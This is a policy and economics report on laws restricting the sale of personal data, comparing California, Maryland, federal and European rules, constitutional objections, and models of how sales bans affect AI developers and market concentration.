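Some well-known critics of technology companies want to end all trade in personal data. They object to the power this data gives companies over the people it describes, and a company can have that power without building a leading AI model. American lawmakers have mostly chosen milder rules, nearly all of which let a company train AI on its own users' data.

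### The case for ending the trade

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that politics has long been a struggle over the most important asset of the day, which was land in ancient times and machines in the industrial age. He expects data to matter more than either, and fears that if a few people control most of it, humanity will split into a ruling elite and everyone else. Meanwhile, people hand over their data in return for free email and funny videos. Harari does not propose a ban on sales. He is unsure how to regulate ownership of something so easy to copy, and warns that giving the data to governments instead could produce digital dictatorships.

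Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wants to ban the sale of personal data. In *Privacy Is Power* (2020), she argues that whoever knows enough about people can predict and influence what they do. Individual consent cannot solve this, because someone who shares their DNA or address book also exposes relatives and friends. Even very capitalist societies ban trade in votes and human organs, and Véliz would treat personal data the same way. A doctor could still keep a patient's records but not sell them.

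The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff objects both to how companies get personal data and to what they do with it. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes companies that record far more about people than their services need, use the surplus to predict behaviour, and sell the predictions to advertisers and others. In her account, the surest way to predict what someone will do is to influence it, so these companies move from watching people to influencing them. She would outlaw the market in predictions. *Sensitive personal information* (2026), a staff analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee of a Californian bill to ban some sales of personal data, quotes her complaint that "ill-gotten human data are concentrated within private corporations".

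These arguments hold even if the data does not make AI more capable. General Motors sold its customers' driving records to data brokers, who turned them into risk scores for car insurers. According to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), the sales came to light after many owners saw their premiums rise or lost their insurance. Those records would probably do little to improve a language model, but they gave insurers power over drivers.

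Véliz and Zuboff want limits on collecting personal data as well as a ban on selling it. Under a sales ban alone, Google could still use people's searches to predict what they will buy, and sell advertisers access to those people without handing over the records.

### What counts as a sale

California defines the sale of personal information broadly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Sensitive personal information* (2026), a business sells personal information when it makes it available to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". This covers outright sales, licences and rentals, as well as swaps, such as user records in exchange for free analytics software. Some makers of exercise machines, including BowFlex, acknowledge in their privacy policies that passing on customers' data may legally count as selling it.

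The definition excludes transfers that a customer requests and transfers to a contractor that processes the data on the company's behalf. It also excludes transfers in a merger or bankruptcy, provided the new owner follows the same privacy rules. For example, a ban on selling personal data would not have stopped xAI from getting X's records when it acquired X.

Californian law also does not treat information as personal if people have made it available to the general public. Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI mostly concern public posts, so even a complete Californian ban on selling personal information might not affect the licences.

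Under California's privacy law, a company "shares" personal data only when it gives the data to a third party for advertising based on what people do across different websites and apps.

A law about sales also does not apply when a company trains a model on its own users' records, because the company does not transfer them to anyone. Another right might help Californians, who can tell a company to use their sensitive information, such as their precise location, only as far as the service requires. But this right does not cover information that a company processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person. A developer could argue that it was teaching a model general skills and had no interest in any individual user.

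### Disclosure

The mildest kind of law lets sellers keep trading personal data but makes them report it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025), a data broker must tell the state each year whether it has sold people's data to, or shared it with, a developer of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, video or audio. The broker answers yes or no, and does not have to name the developer or say what data it sold.

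California published the brokers' first answers in March 2026. The registry covered more than 500 brokers, including General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). Researchers at Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers, or about 6 per cent, that reported selling data to AI developers.

Those 32 brokers did not necessarily sell training data. The question is about who bought the data, so a sale would count even if the developer only used a mailing list to advertise its chatbot. Moody's, PitchBook and Similarweb, which all reported sales to AI developers, are best known for information about companies' finances, investments and web traffic, so some of the sales may have had little to do with consumers' private lives.

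Sales to AI developers can also include personal profiles. California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives a hypothetical example in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). A broker tracks app users' locations and sells shops the names of people who have been nearby. A start-up that says it is designing "the fastest chatbot on the market" buys information from the broker for a retail tool. The broker must determine whether the start-up is an AI developer. If it gets this wrong, even by accident, it faces a fine of $200 for each day the error stays in the registry.

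Errors in the registry seem common. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, names 33 brokers that had reported selling data to, or sharing it with, buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Within days, seven told EPIC that their entries were wrong. One of the seven was Warmly, the start-up whose chief executive refused to sell its internal chats to Mercor. Warmly had also reported supplying people's data to AI developers. Brokers that wrongly answered "no" would be much harder to spot, since nobody had reason to publish their names.

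### Opting out and opting in

California's Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, lets adults tell a company to stop selling their data, but the company may sell it until they do. A company needs permission before it can sell the data of children under 16.

People can opt out only if they know who has their data. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, studied 709 volunteers and found that an average of 2,230 companies had sent Facebook data about each of them. If each opt-out took five minutes, contacting that many companies would take one person 186 hours, or more than four working weeks. From January 2027, browsers in California must offer a setting that automatically sends websites an instruction not to sell a visitor's data. This helps with the sites people visit, but a data broker may have no contact with the people whose data it holds.

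Laws elsewhere usually require consent. The Assembly committee's staff counted 16 states where a company needs a person's permission before selling or sharing their sensitive information. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposes a ban, prefers this approach. It says people already make such choices when an app asks to use their location, and can change their minds later.

Under an opt-in rule, silence counts as refusal instead of consent, which matters a great deal because most people never change a default. But companies can still press people to agree. A coalition of privacy groups told the Assembly committee that people often have to consent just to use a product, and see so many requests that consent has lost its meaning. Neither side offered evidence on how many people would agree if they could refuse without penalty.

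### Deletion on request

California's Delete Act lets residents ask every registered data broker to delete their data by filing one free request on a state website called DROP. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the system at least every 45 days and delete a person's data within 45 days of receiving the request. They must also keep deleting any new data they gather about that person, and may not sell it. If a broker cannot verify a request, it must at least stop selling the data. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) confirmed in October that brokers were processing requests.

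Two laws passed in 2026 go further. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), one requires brokers to check for requests every 30 days. Californians could already ask companies that deal directly with the public to delete data collected from them, and the other law extends this to data those companies have collected about them from elsewhere.

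Under California's Delete Act, a broker owes $200 per request for each day it fails to delete the data. More than 300,000 people were due to have their data deleted when the deadline arrived, according to ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). A broker that held data on all of them and ignored every request could owe $60 million a day. Penalties so far have been much smaller. Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* describes three cases from August and September 2026, all involving companies that failed to register properly. The largest penalty was $116,490.

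Still, 300,000 people is less than 1 per cent of the state's population. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that, before the new system, 145 brokers had reported no deletion requests and another 130 fewer than 100. Together they make up about half the registry. Stanford HAI's researchers found that a majority of brokers ignored disclosure requirements and made requests harder than necessary.

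The Delete Act also has little effect on AI models. A broker must tell its contractors to delete a person's data, but it does not have to recall copies from customers. An AI developer that already bought the data can keep it, along with any model trained on it. The Act covers only data brokers, so a DROP request does not apply to OpenAI's chat logs or Google's search logs.

### Flat bans

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, forbids companies to sell sensitive data, even if a person has agreed to a general consent form. Sensitive data includes information about health, religion, ethnicity and precise location. Oregon passed a narrower law in 2025 that bans the sale of data showing a person's present or past location to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres).

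Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia banned or heavily restricted some sales of sensitive data in 2026. New Jersey's law took effect in June, but regulators soon postponed its registration requirement until spring. They also promised that, when enforcing the law's ban, they would consider complaints that the law was unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

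California's legislature also passed a ban on selling or sharing sensitive personal information, AB 1542, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes his view that a "categorical ban" was "a step too far". Consumer Reports sponsored the bill, and one of its policy analysts called the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers" in the organization's *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*.

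Business groups had argued that the ban would stop useful transfers, even ones customers wanted. A carmaker might be unable to send a driver's location to rescuers after a crash, and shops might be unable to pool warning signs of fraud. Staff on the Assembly committee replied that the ban would not affect these transfers because "sharing" covers only advertising. But the bill also banned selling, which covers any disclosure in return for something valuable, and shops that swap fraud data might well be giving each other something valuable. The crash example is a weaker objection, since a transfer the customer has asked for is not a sale.

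AB 1542 could have affected AI developers more than its supporters' examples suggest. Supporters mostly discussed location data that could reveal a visit to a clinic or a protest, but California's list of sensitive information also includes emails and text messages, which AI companies now buy from failed businesses. The state's privacy law applies only to companies with tens of millions of dollars in revenue or large quantities of personal data, so a ban might have complicated a sale like Spirit Airlines' but missed most small start-ups. Its effect on such a sale would have depended on how the courts treated de-identified messages.

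Supporters of the bill said that sensitive information "will stay with the business we have initially provided it to". Privacy campaigners see this as the purpose of a ban. A ban would also leave the companies with the most users holding the most data.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed limits on brokers' sales of financial records and Social Security numbers, but it withdrew them under President Trump. In June 2026 Representative Mary Gay Scanlon and Senator Elizabeth Warren put forward the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*. The bill would ban brokers from selling health or location data and ban anyone else from selling it to them. Health data would include questions people type into an AI system.

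Enforcement would be tough by American standards. A violation could cost up to 15 per cent of the parent company's annual revenue, individuals could sue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would get $1 billion to enforce the law. eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) says the bill faces a difficult path through Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

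### One fitness app under three sets of rules

eWeek describes the bill as a general ban on buying and selling health and location data. The text is narrower, as an example shows. Suppose a fitness app has recorded the routes of 100,000 runners, accurate to a few metres, and its owner is large enough for state privacy laws to apply. The routes show where most of the runners live, because most runs start and end at home.

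| What the owner does | California's current law | Maryland's current law | The federal bill, if passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells the logs to a data broker | Legal unless the runner has opted out | Banned | Banned unless the runner authorises it |
| Sells the logs directly to an AI developer | Legal unless the runner has opted out | Banned | Legal, unless the developer is also a broker |
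| Trains its own model on the logs | Legal, though runners may be able to limit it | Legal only if strictly necessary for a service the runner asked for | Legal |
| Sells the whole company to an AI developer | Not a sale of data | Not a sale of data, but the limits on use remain | Legal, unless the developer is also a broker |

The federal bill would allow the direct sale to an AI developer because of how it defines a broker. A broker sells data about people that it did not collect directly from them. The app's owner collected the routes from the runners, so it is not a broker. The AI developer is not one either if it sells access to a model and not to the data. The bill would prohibit the deal if the same logs reached the developer through a broker.

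In California, a runner can make a data broker delete its copy of their data by filing a request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The request does not cover the runner's fitness app, because the app has a direct relationship with its users, so the runner must contact the app's company separately.

Maryland's law is the only one of the three that clearly restricts the app's own training. It allows a company to collect, process or share sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary for a product or service that the person has requested. Training a model to suggest new running routes might pass that test if runners had asked for suggestions, but training a general chatbot on their routes probably would not. This rule gets less attention than the law's separate ban on sales, but it matters more for AI because it applies even when the data never leaves the company.

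### Consent to train

Some federal proposals would regulate AI training itself. The AI CONSENT Act, described in *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers’ Consent* (Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján), would require online platforms to tell people before training AI on their personal data and to get their express consent. The FTC would enforce the requirement. Platforms could no longer turn on training by default and leave users to find the opt-out setting, as the major chatbot companies now do.

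The bill would also have the FTC study whether companies can still de-identify data effectively as AI improves. This matters because if a company can remove names from its chat logs and then treat the logs as no longer personal, it may not need consent to train on them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that used their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without express prior consent. They would not have to wait for a regulator to act, but they would have to find out that a company had used their data, which is hard because developers disclose only general descriptions of their training data. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed restrictions on training without consent as part of a broader federal AI law. None of these proposals had become law by December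 2026.

### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a company sells personal data. The company needs a legal ground for anything it does with the data, including training a model on its own users' posts. Consent is one ground, but AI developers usually prefer another, legitimate interests, which does not require them to ask for permission first.

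To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must pass three tests. It must have a lawful and clearly stated purpose, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and people's rights and interests must not outweigh the developer's. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that AI training could pass these tests, depending on the circumstances. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. Meta can use the posts unless users object. For especially sensitive data, such as health records, a developer normally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception.

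European law therefore covers first-party data, which most American laws on data sales do not, but it often lets a company train on that data without asking for consent. The AI CONSENT Act would be stricter on this point. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. By contrast, regulators' stricter test for anonymous data, from July 2026, makes it harder for developers to argue that the GDPR does not apply.

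### The free-speech objection

American restrictions, unlike European ones, can be challenged under the First Amendment. Companies that sell data argue that the sale is a form of protected speech, and they rely mainly on the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, without the patients' names. Companies such as IMS Health turned these records into reports for drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches to each doctor. Vermont banned the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed. The US Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

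Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, saw a strong argument that the records were speech but did not settle the question. He objected that Vermont had singled out one use and one group of speakers, since researchers and others could still get the records but drug marketers could not. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), the legal scholar Jane Bambauer goes further and argues that the First Amendment should generally protect data, because people need information to learn and form opinions.

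Defenders of privacy laws reply that the ruling was about Vermont's selective approach. Kennedy wrote that the state could have protected privacy with a more coherent policy that allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances. Neil Richards, another legal scholar, argues in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015) that most rules on the commercial data trade are ordinary business regulation. The three dissenting justices took a similar view of Vermont's law.

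Maryland's ban looks fairly safe by this reasoning, since it applies to almost any buyer and any purpose. The federal health and location bill is more open to challenge because it singles out brokers, although it does not single out any use their customers make of the data. A law that banned sales only to AI developers, and let advertisers and insurers keep buying the same data, would most resemble Vermont's. An exception for people who consent might not save it, because Vermont's law had one too. AI companies could raise a similar objection to the consent-to-train bills, which also restrict one use. A legislature that wanted to keep personal data from AI developers would have a stronger legal position if it banned the sale to everyone, but it would also have to confront every other industry that buys the data.

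## What sales restrictions do to market concentration

If a ban on selling personal data survived a court challenge, it would still let companies train on their own users' records, which suggests it would increase concentration. But it could reduce concentration if the largest companies were also the main buyers. Some economic models support allowing data markets, and others support closing them. Europe's privacy law and Apple's rules for iPhone apps provide some evidence of what happens when less data moves between companies.

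### A model in which a ban wastes data

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model an economy with many firms, using makers of self-driving cars as their example. Every unit a firm sells yields one unit of data, much as every mile driven does. A firm's output is

Y = D^η L

L is the number of workers, D is the amount of data, and η sets how much output depends on data. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, based on a rough guess that data accounts for about 5 per cent of the economy. With ten times as much data, the same workforce would then produce 15 per cent more.

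A firm learns from its own customers and from other firms' customers:

D = [αu + (1 − α)sN]Y

Here u is the share of its own data that the firm uses, s is the share of other firms' data that it can get, and N is the number of firms. The constant α, set at 0.5, weighs the firm's own data against everyone else's. Data is non-rival, meaning all N firms can learn from the same records at once, so the second term grows with the number of firms. A ban on sales sets s to zero.

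In the model, selling data reduces people's privacy and makes it easier for a competitor to take over the seller's product. The yearly risk of a takeover is 0.2s², where s is the share of its data the firm sells, so a firm that sells everything faces a 20 per cent risk. Firms therefore sell very little. A takeover hurts the public much less than it hurts the firm's owners, because somebody still makes the product. If consumers owned the data, they would ignore the risk to the firm and sell more widely. Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, suggest that Tesla's customers could sell their driving records to its competitors as well as to Tesla.

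| Rule | Share of data sold to other firms | Number of firms | Yearly risk that a competitor replaces a firm | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal planner | 56% | 100,200 | 6.4% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 95,500 | 4.8% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 13% | 86,700 | 0.3% | 0.925 |
| Sales banned | 0 | 84,300 | 0 | 0.396 |

A welfare score of 0.396 means that people are as badly off as they would be in the ideal economy with 60 per cent less consumption. The privacy they gain is worth only about 3 per cent of consumption. Tonetti told the American Economic Association (2020) that such a law protects privacy "in a really costly way". The exact scores depend on the version of the model, but the ranking is the same in slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in March 2020, where consumer ownership scores 0.989, firm ownership 0.892 and a ban 0.343.

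The ban does so much damage mainly because the model has so many firms. When 95,500 firms can buy about half of one another's data, each has about 47,000 times as much data per unit of output as it would under a ban. Data has little weight in the formula, but a difference that large still doubles consumption. Frontier AI is much closer to an industry with ten equal firms. With N = 10 and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives output only about 11 per cent higher with sales than without.

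Jones and Tonetti also assume that any firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. In *Is Data Nonrivalrous*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that Tesla's systems might be so distinctive that records from Uber and Waymo would be useless to it. If so, a ban on selling those records to Tesla would waste nothing. The assumption seems reasonable for plain text, which any language model can use, but less so for one company's chat logs, which record the failures of its own model.

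In Jones and Tonetti's model, the number of firms is nearly the same whether firms own the data or its sale is banned, but a ban removes any risk that established firms will be replaced. Firms in the model would like to merge into one so that each could use all the data. A ban on sales would leave that motive in place and prevent firms from trading data instead. Since California does not count a merger as a sale of data, a company there could still get a competitor's records by buying the competitor.

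### A model in which closing the market helps

One person's data can reveal things about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can make a data market harmful. Suppose a platform wants to predict the disease risk of two sisters, Ana and Beth. The correlation between their risks, ρ, is 0.9, and each sister's data gives a noisy reading of her own risk. The platform's knowledge of each sister's risk is measured by the reduction in its average squared error, with perfect knowledge scoring 1. If each unit of knowledge is worth 1 to the platform, but keeping it private is worth 2 to the sister it describes, any sale does more harm than good.

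If the platform bought only Ana's data, it would learn 0.5 about her and 0.405 about Beth. Ana would want at least 2 × 0.5 = 1 for her lost privacy, and the platform would pay at most 0.5 + 0.405 = 0.905, so they would not make a deal.

But the platform can make an offer to both sisters. If Beth sells, the platform already knows 0.405 about Ana, and Ana's own data adds only 0.222. She has less left to protect, so she will accept 2 × 0.222 = 0.444. Beth is in the same position. The general formula for the price is

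p = v(2 − ρ²)² / [2(4 − ρ²)]

where v is the value each person places on her privacy. With no correlation, the price would be 1. At a correlation of 0.9, it is less than half that, and the platform pays less for both sisters' data than Ana alone would have demanded.

Each sister loses 1.254 in privacy and receives 0.444, so she ends up 0.81 worse off. The platform gains information worth 1.254 and pays the sisters 0.888 in total, for a profit of 0.366. Together, the sisters and the platform lose 1.254, which they would avoid if the government closed the market.

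The sisters could also protect themselves by both refusing to sell, because each would then demand 1 again and the platform's offer of 0.444 would fail. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are possible, the platform can bring about the one it prefers. That assumption is plausible for millions of strangers, who cannot easily agree to refuse, but less so for a well-organised union.

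Closing the market does not always help, because some people value their privacy less than the platform values their data, and their sales create a benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a closure raises total welfare if these benefits are smaller than the harm the same sales do to people who care more about privacy. In their example with two communities of ten people, members of the first value their privacy at 0.9. If the correlation between people in different communities is only 0.1, their formulas imply that closing the market is certain to help when members of the second community value their privacy at more than about 2.25.

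Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. People may split up between platforms so that others reveal less about them, but they then lose the benefits of all using the same service.

### Which market a law would close

These models describe different markets. Jones and Tonetti's ban stops firms from selling data to one another, while Acemoglu and colleagues' closure stops people from giving data to a platform at all, even in exchange for a free service. The closure would keep Google from collecting searches, but most American laws and bills on data sales would not. *Too Much Data* therefore supports limits on collection much more than limits on resale, and its argument is about welfare rather than concentration.

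The two teams disagree about letting consumers own and sell their data. Jones and Tonetti find this almost ideal, but in their model one consumer's sale reveals nothing about anyone else. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the same arrangement can leave everyone but the platform worse off. Which result applies probably depends on the type of data. A driver who sells footage of a road junction reveals little about other drivers, while someone who sells their DNA sequence reveals a lot about their relatives. Chat logs include both kinds, since one user may ask about a software bug and another about her mother's illness.

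A sales ban can also raise product prices. In *Privacy for Sale*, Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) model a monopolist that can sell the record of each purchase to, for example, an advertiser. Income from the records gives the seller a reason to cut its price and attract more customers, and a ban removes that reason. Whether customers gain overall from a ban depends partly on which of them most mind the use of their data. A ban looks better if the people who value the product most also mind most, because a price cut tends to compensate them too little for their lost privacy. If the people who value the product most mind least, the lower price is worth more to them than the privacy.

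Dworczak and colleagues also study a market in which the seller can make enforceable promises not to pass on a customer's record. Customers can then choose between a cheaper product with data sales and a more expensive one without them. They find that unrestricted sales, a ban and this kind of market can each be best for all consumers in some circumstances. Their model has only one seller, so it cannot show what happens to concentration. But under a ban, an entrant that relies on data sales to keep its app free would have to replace that income, while a company with its own advertising business would not.

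### A platform, an entrant and a broker

Since Jones and Tonetti treat all firms as equals, a simpler calculation is more useful for comparing a leader with a newcomer. In this invented example, a platform holds 100 units of data, an entrant holds 10, and a data broker offers 50 more. All units are equally useful and none overlap. The part of a model's error that comes from limited data falls in proportion to D^-0.28, where D is the amount of data, as in the Chinchilla scaling law.

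| Who gets the broker's data | Platform's data | Entrant's data | Entrant's data-limited error, relative to the platform's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 150 | 60 | 1.3 times |
| Nobody, because of a ban | 100 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| Only the platform | 150 | 10 | 2.1 times |
| Only the entrant | 100 | 60 | 1.2 times |

If both companies had been buying data, a ban would raise this part of the platform's error by 12 per cent and the entrant's by 65 per cent, because the 50 units each would lose equal half of the platform's remaining 100 but five times the entrant's remaining 10. If only the platform had been buying, the ban would hurt it alone and narrow the gap slightly.

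More generally, because the platform started with ten times as much data as the entrant, a ban narrows the gap only if the platform had been buying more than ten times as much. If the platform buys all 50 units, the entrant must be buying fewer than five for a ban to narrow the gap. A ban therefore helps the entrant catch up only where the platform was the only buyer, or nearly the only one.

Both situations occur in real markets. Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, while Spirit Airlines agreed to sell its records only to Google. Makers of practice tasks grant exclusivity to customers who pay several times the non-exclusive price. Where a leader has bought exclusivity, stopping exclusive deals would help the entrant more than stopping all sales. Ending these deals would move the companies from the third row of the table to the first, if the entrant could afford the data.

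The corrected version of the Chinchilla law has a higher exponent, about 0.37, which gives ratios of 1.4 when both companies buy, 2.3 under a ban and 2.7 when only the platform buys. The order stays the same. The ratios look large because they leave out the rest of the model's error. If 100 units represented 15 trillion tokens and both companies built models with a trillion parameters, the published law would put the entrant's total error about 1 per cent above the platform's when both buy and 4 per cent above it under a ban. Gaps that small can still matter for difficult tasks.

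The calculation probably understates how much a ban harms entrants in one respect. A large platform is likely to have some of the broker's data already. If 40 of the 50 units duplicated the platform's own records, buying all 50 would take the platform only from 100 to 110, while the entrant could still go from 10 to 60.

### Websites and their suppliers under the GDPR

When someone opens a news website, their browser usually also contacts other companies that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. Many of these suppliers receive an identifier for the visitor's browser. Researchers can see these contacts, so the industry offers a rare chance to observe personal data moving between businesses. The European Union began enforcing the GDPR on 25 May 2018. The law made the transfers riskier, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, but did not ban them.

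For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. They measured a supplier's market share by the number of websites that used it, and concentration by the sum of the squared shares.

| Change from before enforcement | All suppliers | Advertising suppliers |
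| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers per website, after one week | −14% | −24% |
| Suppliers per website, at the end of 2018 | 0% | −6% |
| Concentration, after one week | +17% | +25% |
| Concentration, at the end of 2018 | +1% | +6% |

Google and Facebook account for the early increase in concentration. Among the other suppliers, concentration fell by 6.2 per cent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Concentration also rose more among suppliers that probably used personal data (19.3 per cent) than among those that probably did not (5.6 per cent).

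Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites' own choices increased concentration. Their managers may have thought that a large supplier offered a better product or was more likely to obey the law. People might have been readier to give consent to a company they had heard of, but that does not seem to explain the result, because concentration rose by almost the same number of points on websites with privacy-consent software as on those without it.

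Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample. They tracked more than 110,000 websites for 12 months before enforcement and six months after it. Every large supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share of important markets such as advertising and analytics grew. Less popular websites reduced their use of suppliers the most. Websites outside the EU with no European audience also reduced theirs, although the law did not apply to them.

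The rebound later in 2018 could mean that privacy rules cause only brief disruption, or that websites learned they could ignore the rules, since European regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show how many more suppliers websites would have added without it. The sharp change in the first week is stronger evidence, and it supports the view that making transfers riskier favours large suppliers, at least for a while. It doesn't show that Google raised its prices, which the researchers could not observe.

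### Apps, storage and start-ups

The GDPR seems to have done more lasting damage among mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The drop in new apps matters for concentration because small companies use new products to challenge large ones. But the GDPR also regulates how an app collects and handles its own users' data. Many developers may have left because of compliance costs, which a simple ban on sales would not impose on apps that never sold data.

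Firms in the EU also cut their data storage by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent relative to similar American firms. These figures come from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which examined seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. The paper estimates that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. Storage is an imperfect measure of useful data, since a company may delete old files it never needed.

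Some studies found less harm. Aridor, Che and Salz found that an intermediary working with online travel companies could observe 12.5 per cent fewer consumers than before. However, it could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. Johnson and colleagues mention a study by Zhuo and others that found no effect on how internet networks connect to one another. That result is reassuring about the internet's infrastructure but is only weak evidence about competition between the companies that use it.

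There is less evidence about AI companies, and it concerns compliance more than market share. *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (Bessen et al., 2020), a survey of AI start-ups, found that many of those with European customers had created new jobs or moved resources to deal with the law. Such costs take up a larger share of a 20-person company's budget than of Google's.

### Apple's limits on tracking

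Apple's tracking rules more closely resemble a restriction on transfers between companies. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. A company can still use data about what people do in its own app. For example, a shopping app can recommend shoes to someone who looked at shoes there, but it needs permission to tell Facebook about that visit for advertising.

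Meta was one of the companies hurt most by Apple's change, even though it had more first-party data than almost any other company. Its advertising system relied on apps and online shops to report what people did after seeing an ad. In early 2022, Meta estimated that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. This resembles the case in which the platform was the main recipient of outside data, except that businesses gave Meta the data to improve their advertising and did not sell it for cash.

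A rule that weakens a large platform can also hurt the small businesses that use its services, as Meta's loss did. Aridor, Che and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024) that online retailers that depended heavily on Meta's advertising lost revenue, and that small retailers suffered most. They had used Meta's data to find customers instead of collecting their own.

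App developers coped better than many people had feared. In *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) found that developers adapted rather than withdrawing from Apple's store. Apps did disappear after the GDPR, so losing shared data may be easier to survive than broad compliance duties. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies cover different stores, years and rules.

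Apple wrote these rules while also selling advertising and running the store. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined the company €150 million for how it had applied them, and found that the system particularly harmed smaller publishers. A legislature writing a restriction would not have this conflict of interest, although large companies might still lobby for a version that suits them.

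### From advertising to model training

The preference for large partners could easily carry over to AI. A failing company that sells its emails faces a legal risk if the buyer misuses them, much as a website does when it shares visitors' data. Google could pay a contractor to de-identify Spirit's records and accept an independent assessor. A start-up that bid the same price might not be able to do the same. Rules that allow sales under demanding conditions could therefore favour large developers.

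Advertising firms depend more on knowing who someone is than AI developers do. Apple's rules hurt Meta because Meta could no longer connect an advertisement on Facebook with a purchase elsewhere. A developer training a coding model does not need that connection. If the law lets companies sell de-identified data, a ban on selling personal data might disrupt advertising a great deal but barely affect AI training. The effect on AI developers would be larger if the ban also covered workplace messages and licences for social media posts.

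The timing of a sales ban matters more in AI than in advertising. Shopping profiles soon go out of date, so an advertiser that loses its supply of new data gradually loses its advantage. An AI developer that trained a model on licensed posts before a ban could keep the model, while a company founded afterwards could not buy the same posts. The ban would give the older company an advantage that studies of website suppliers could not measure, although that advantage would shrink as the posts aged and newcomers found substitutes.

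## Stopping data sales to Chinese AI companies

The United States also restricts data sales to hold back rival countries. Since April 2025 a federal programme has barred American companies from selling large sets of Americans' personal data to Chinese buyers. It does not cover most of what Chinese AI developers buy from American data vendors, such as programming tasks and simulated workplaces. In September 2026 Ibrahim Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposed extending the programme to that material. His plan would slow Chinese developers only if they could not easily make similar data, buy it elsewhere or copy the answers of American models.

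### How the Data Security Program works

Executive Order 14117 relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings with foreign countries. The order required the Justice Department to write detailed rules, which are called the Data Security Program. The final rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), bans some transactions, restricts others and lets the department license exceptions.

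The rule names six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It limits data access for their governments, for companies based in, or at least half owned from, those countries, and for foreigners who live there or work for such companies. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company generally counts as American, but it may not sell the data to its parent. Any American person or company must comply if a deal could give one of the restricted parties access to the data, according to the *U.S. Data Security Program Cheat Sheet*.

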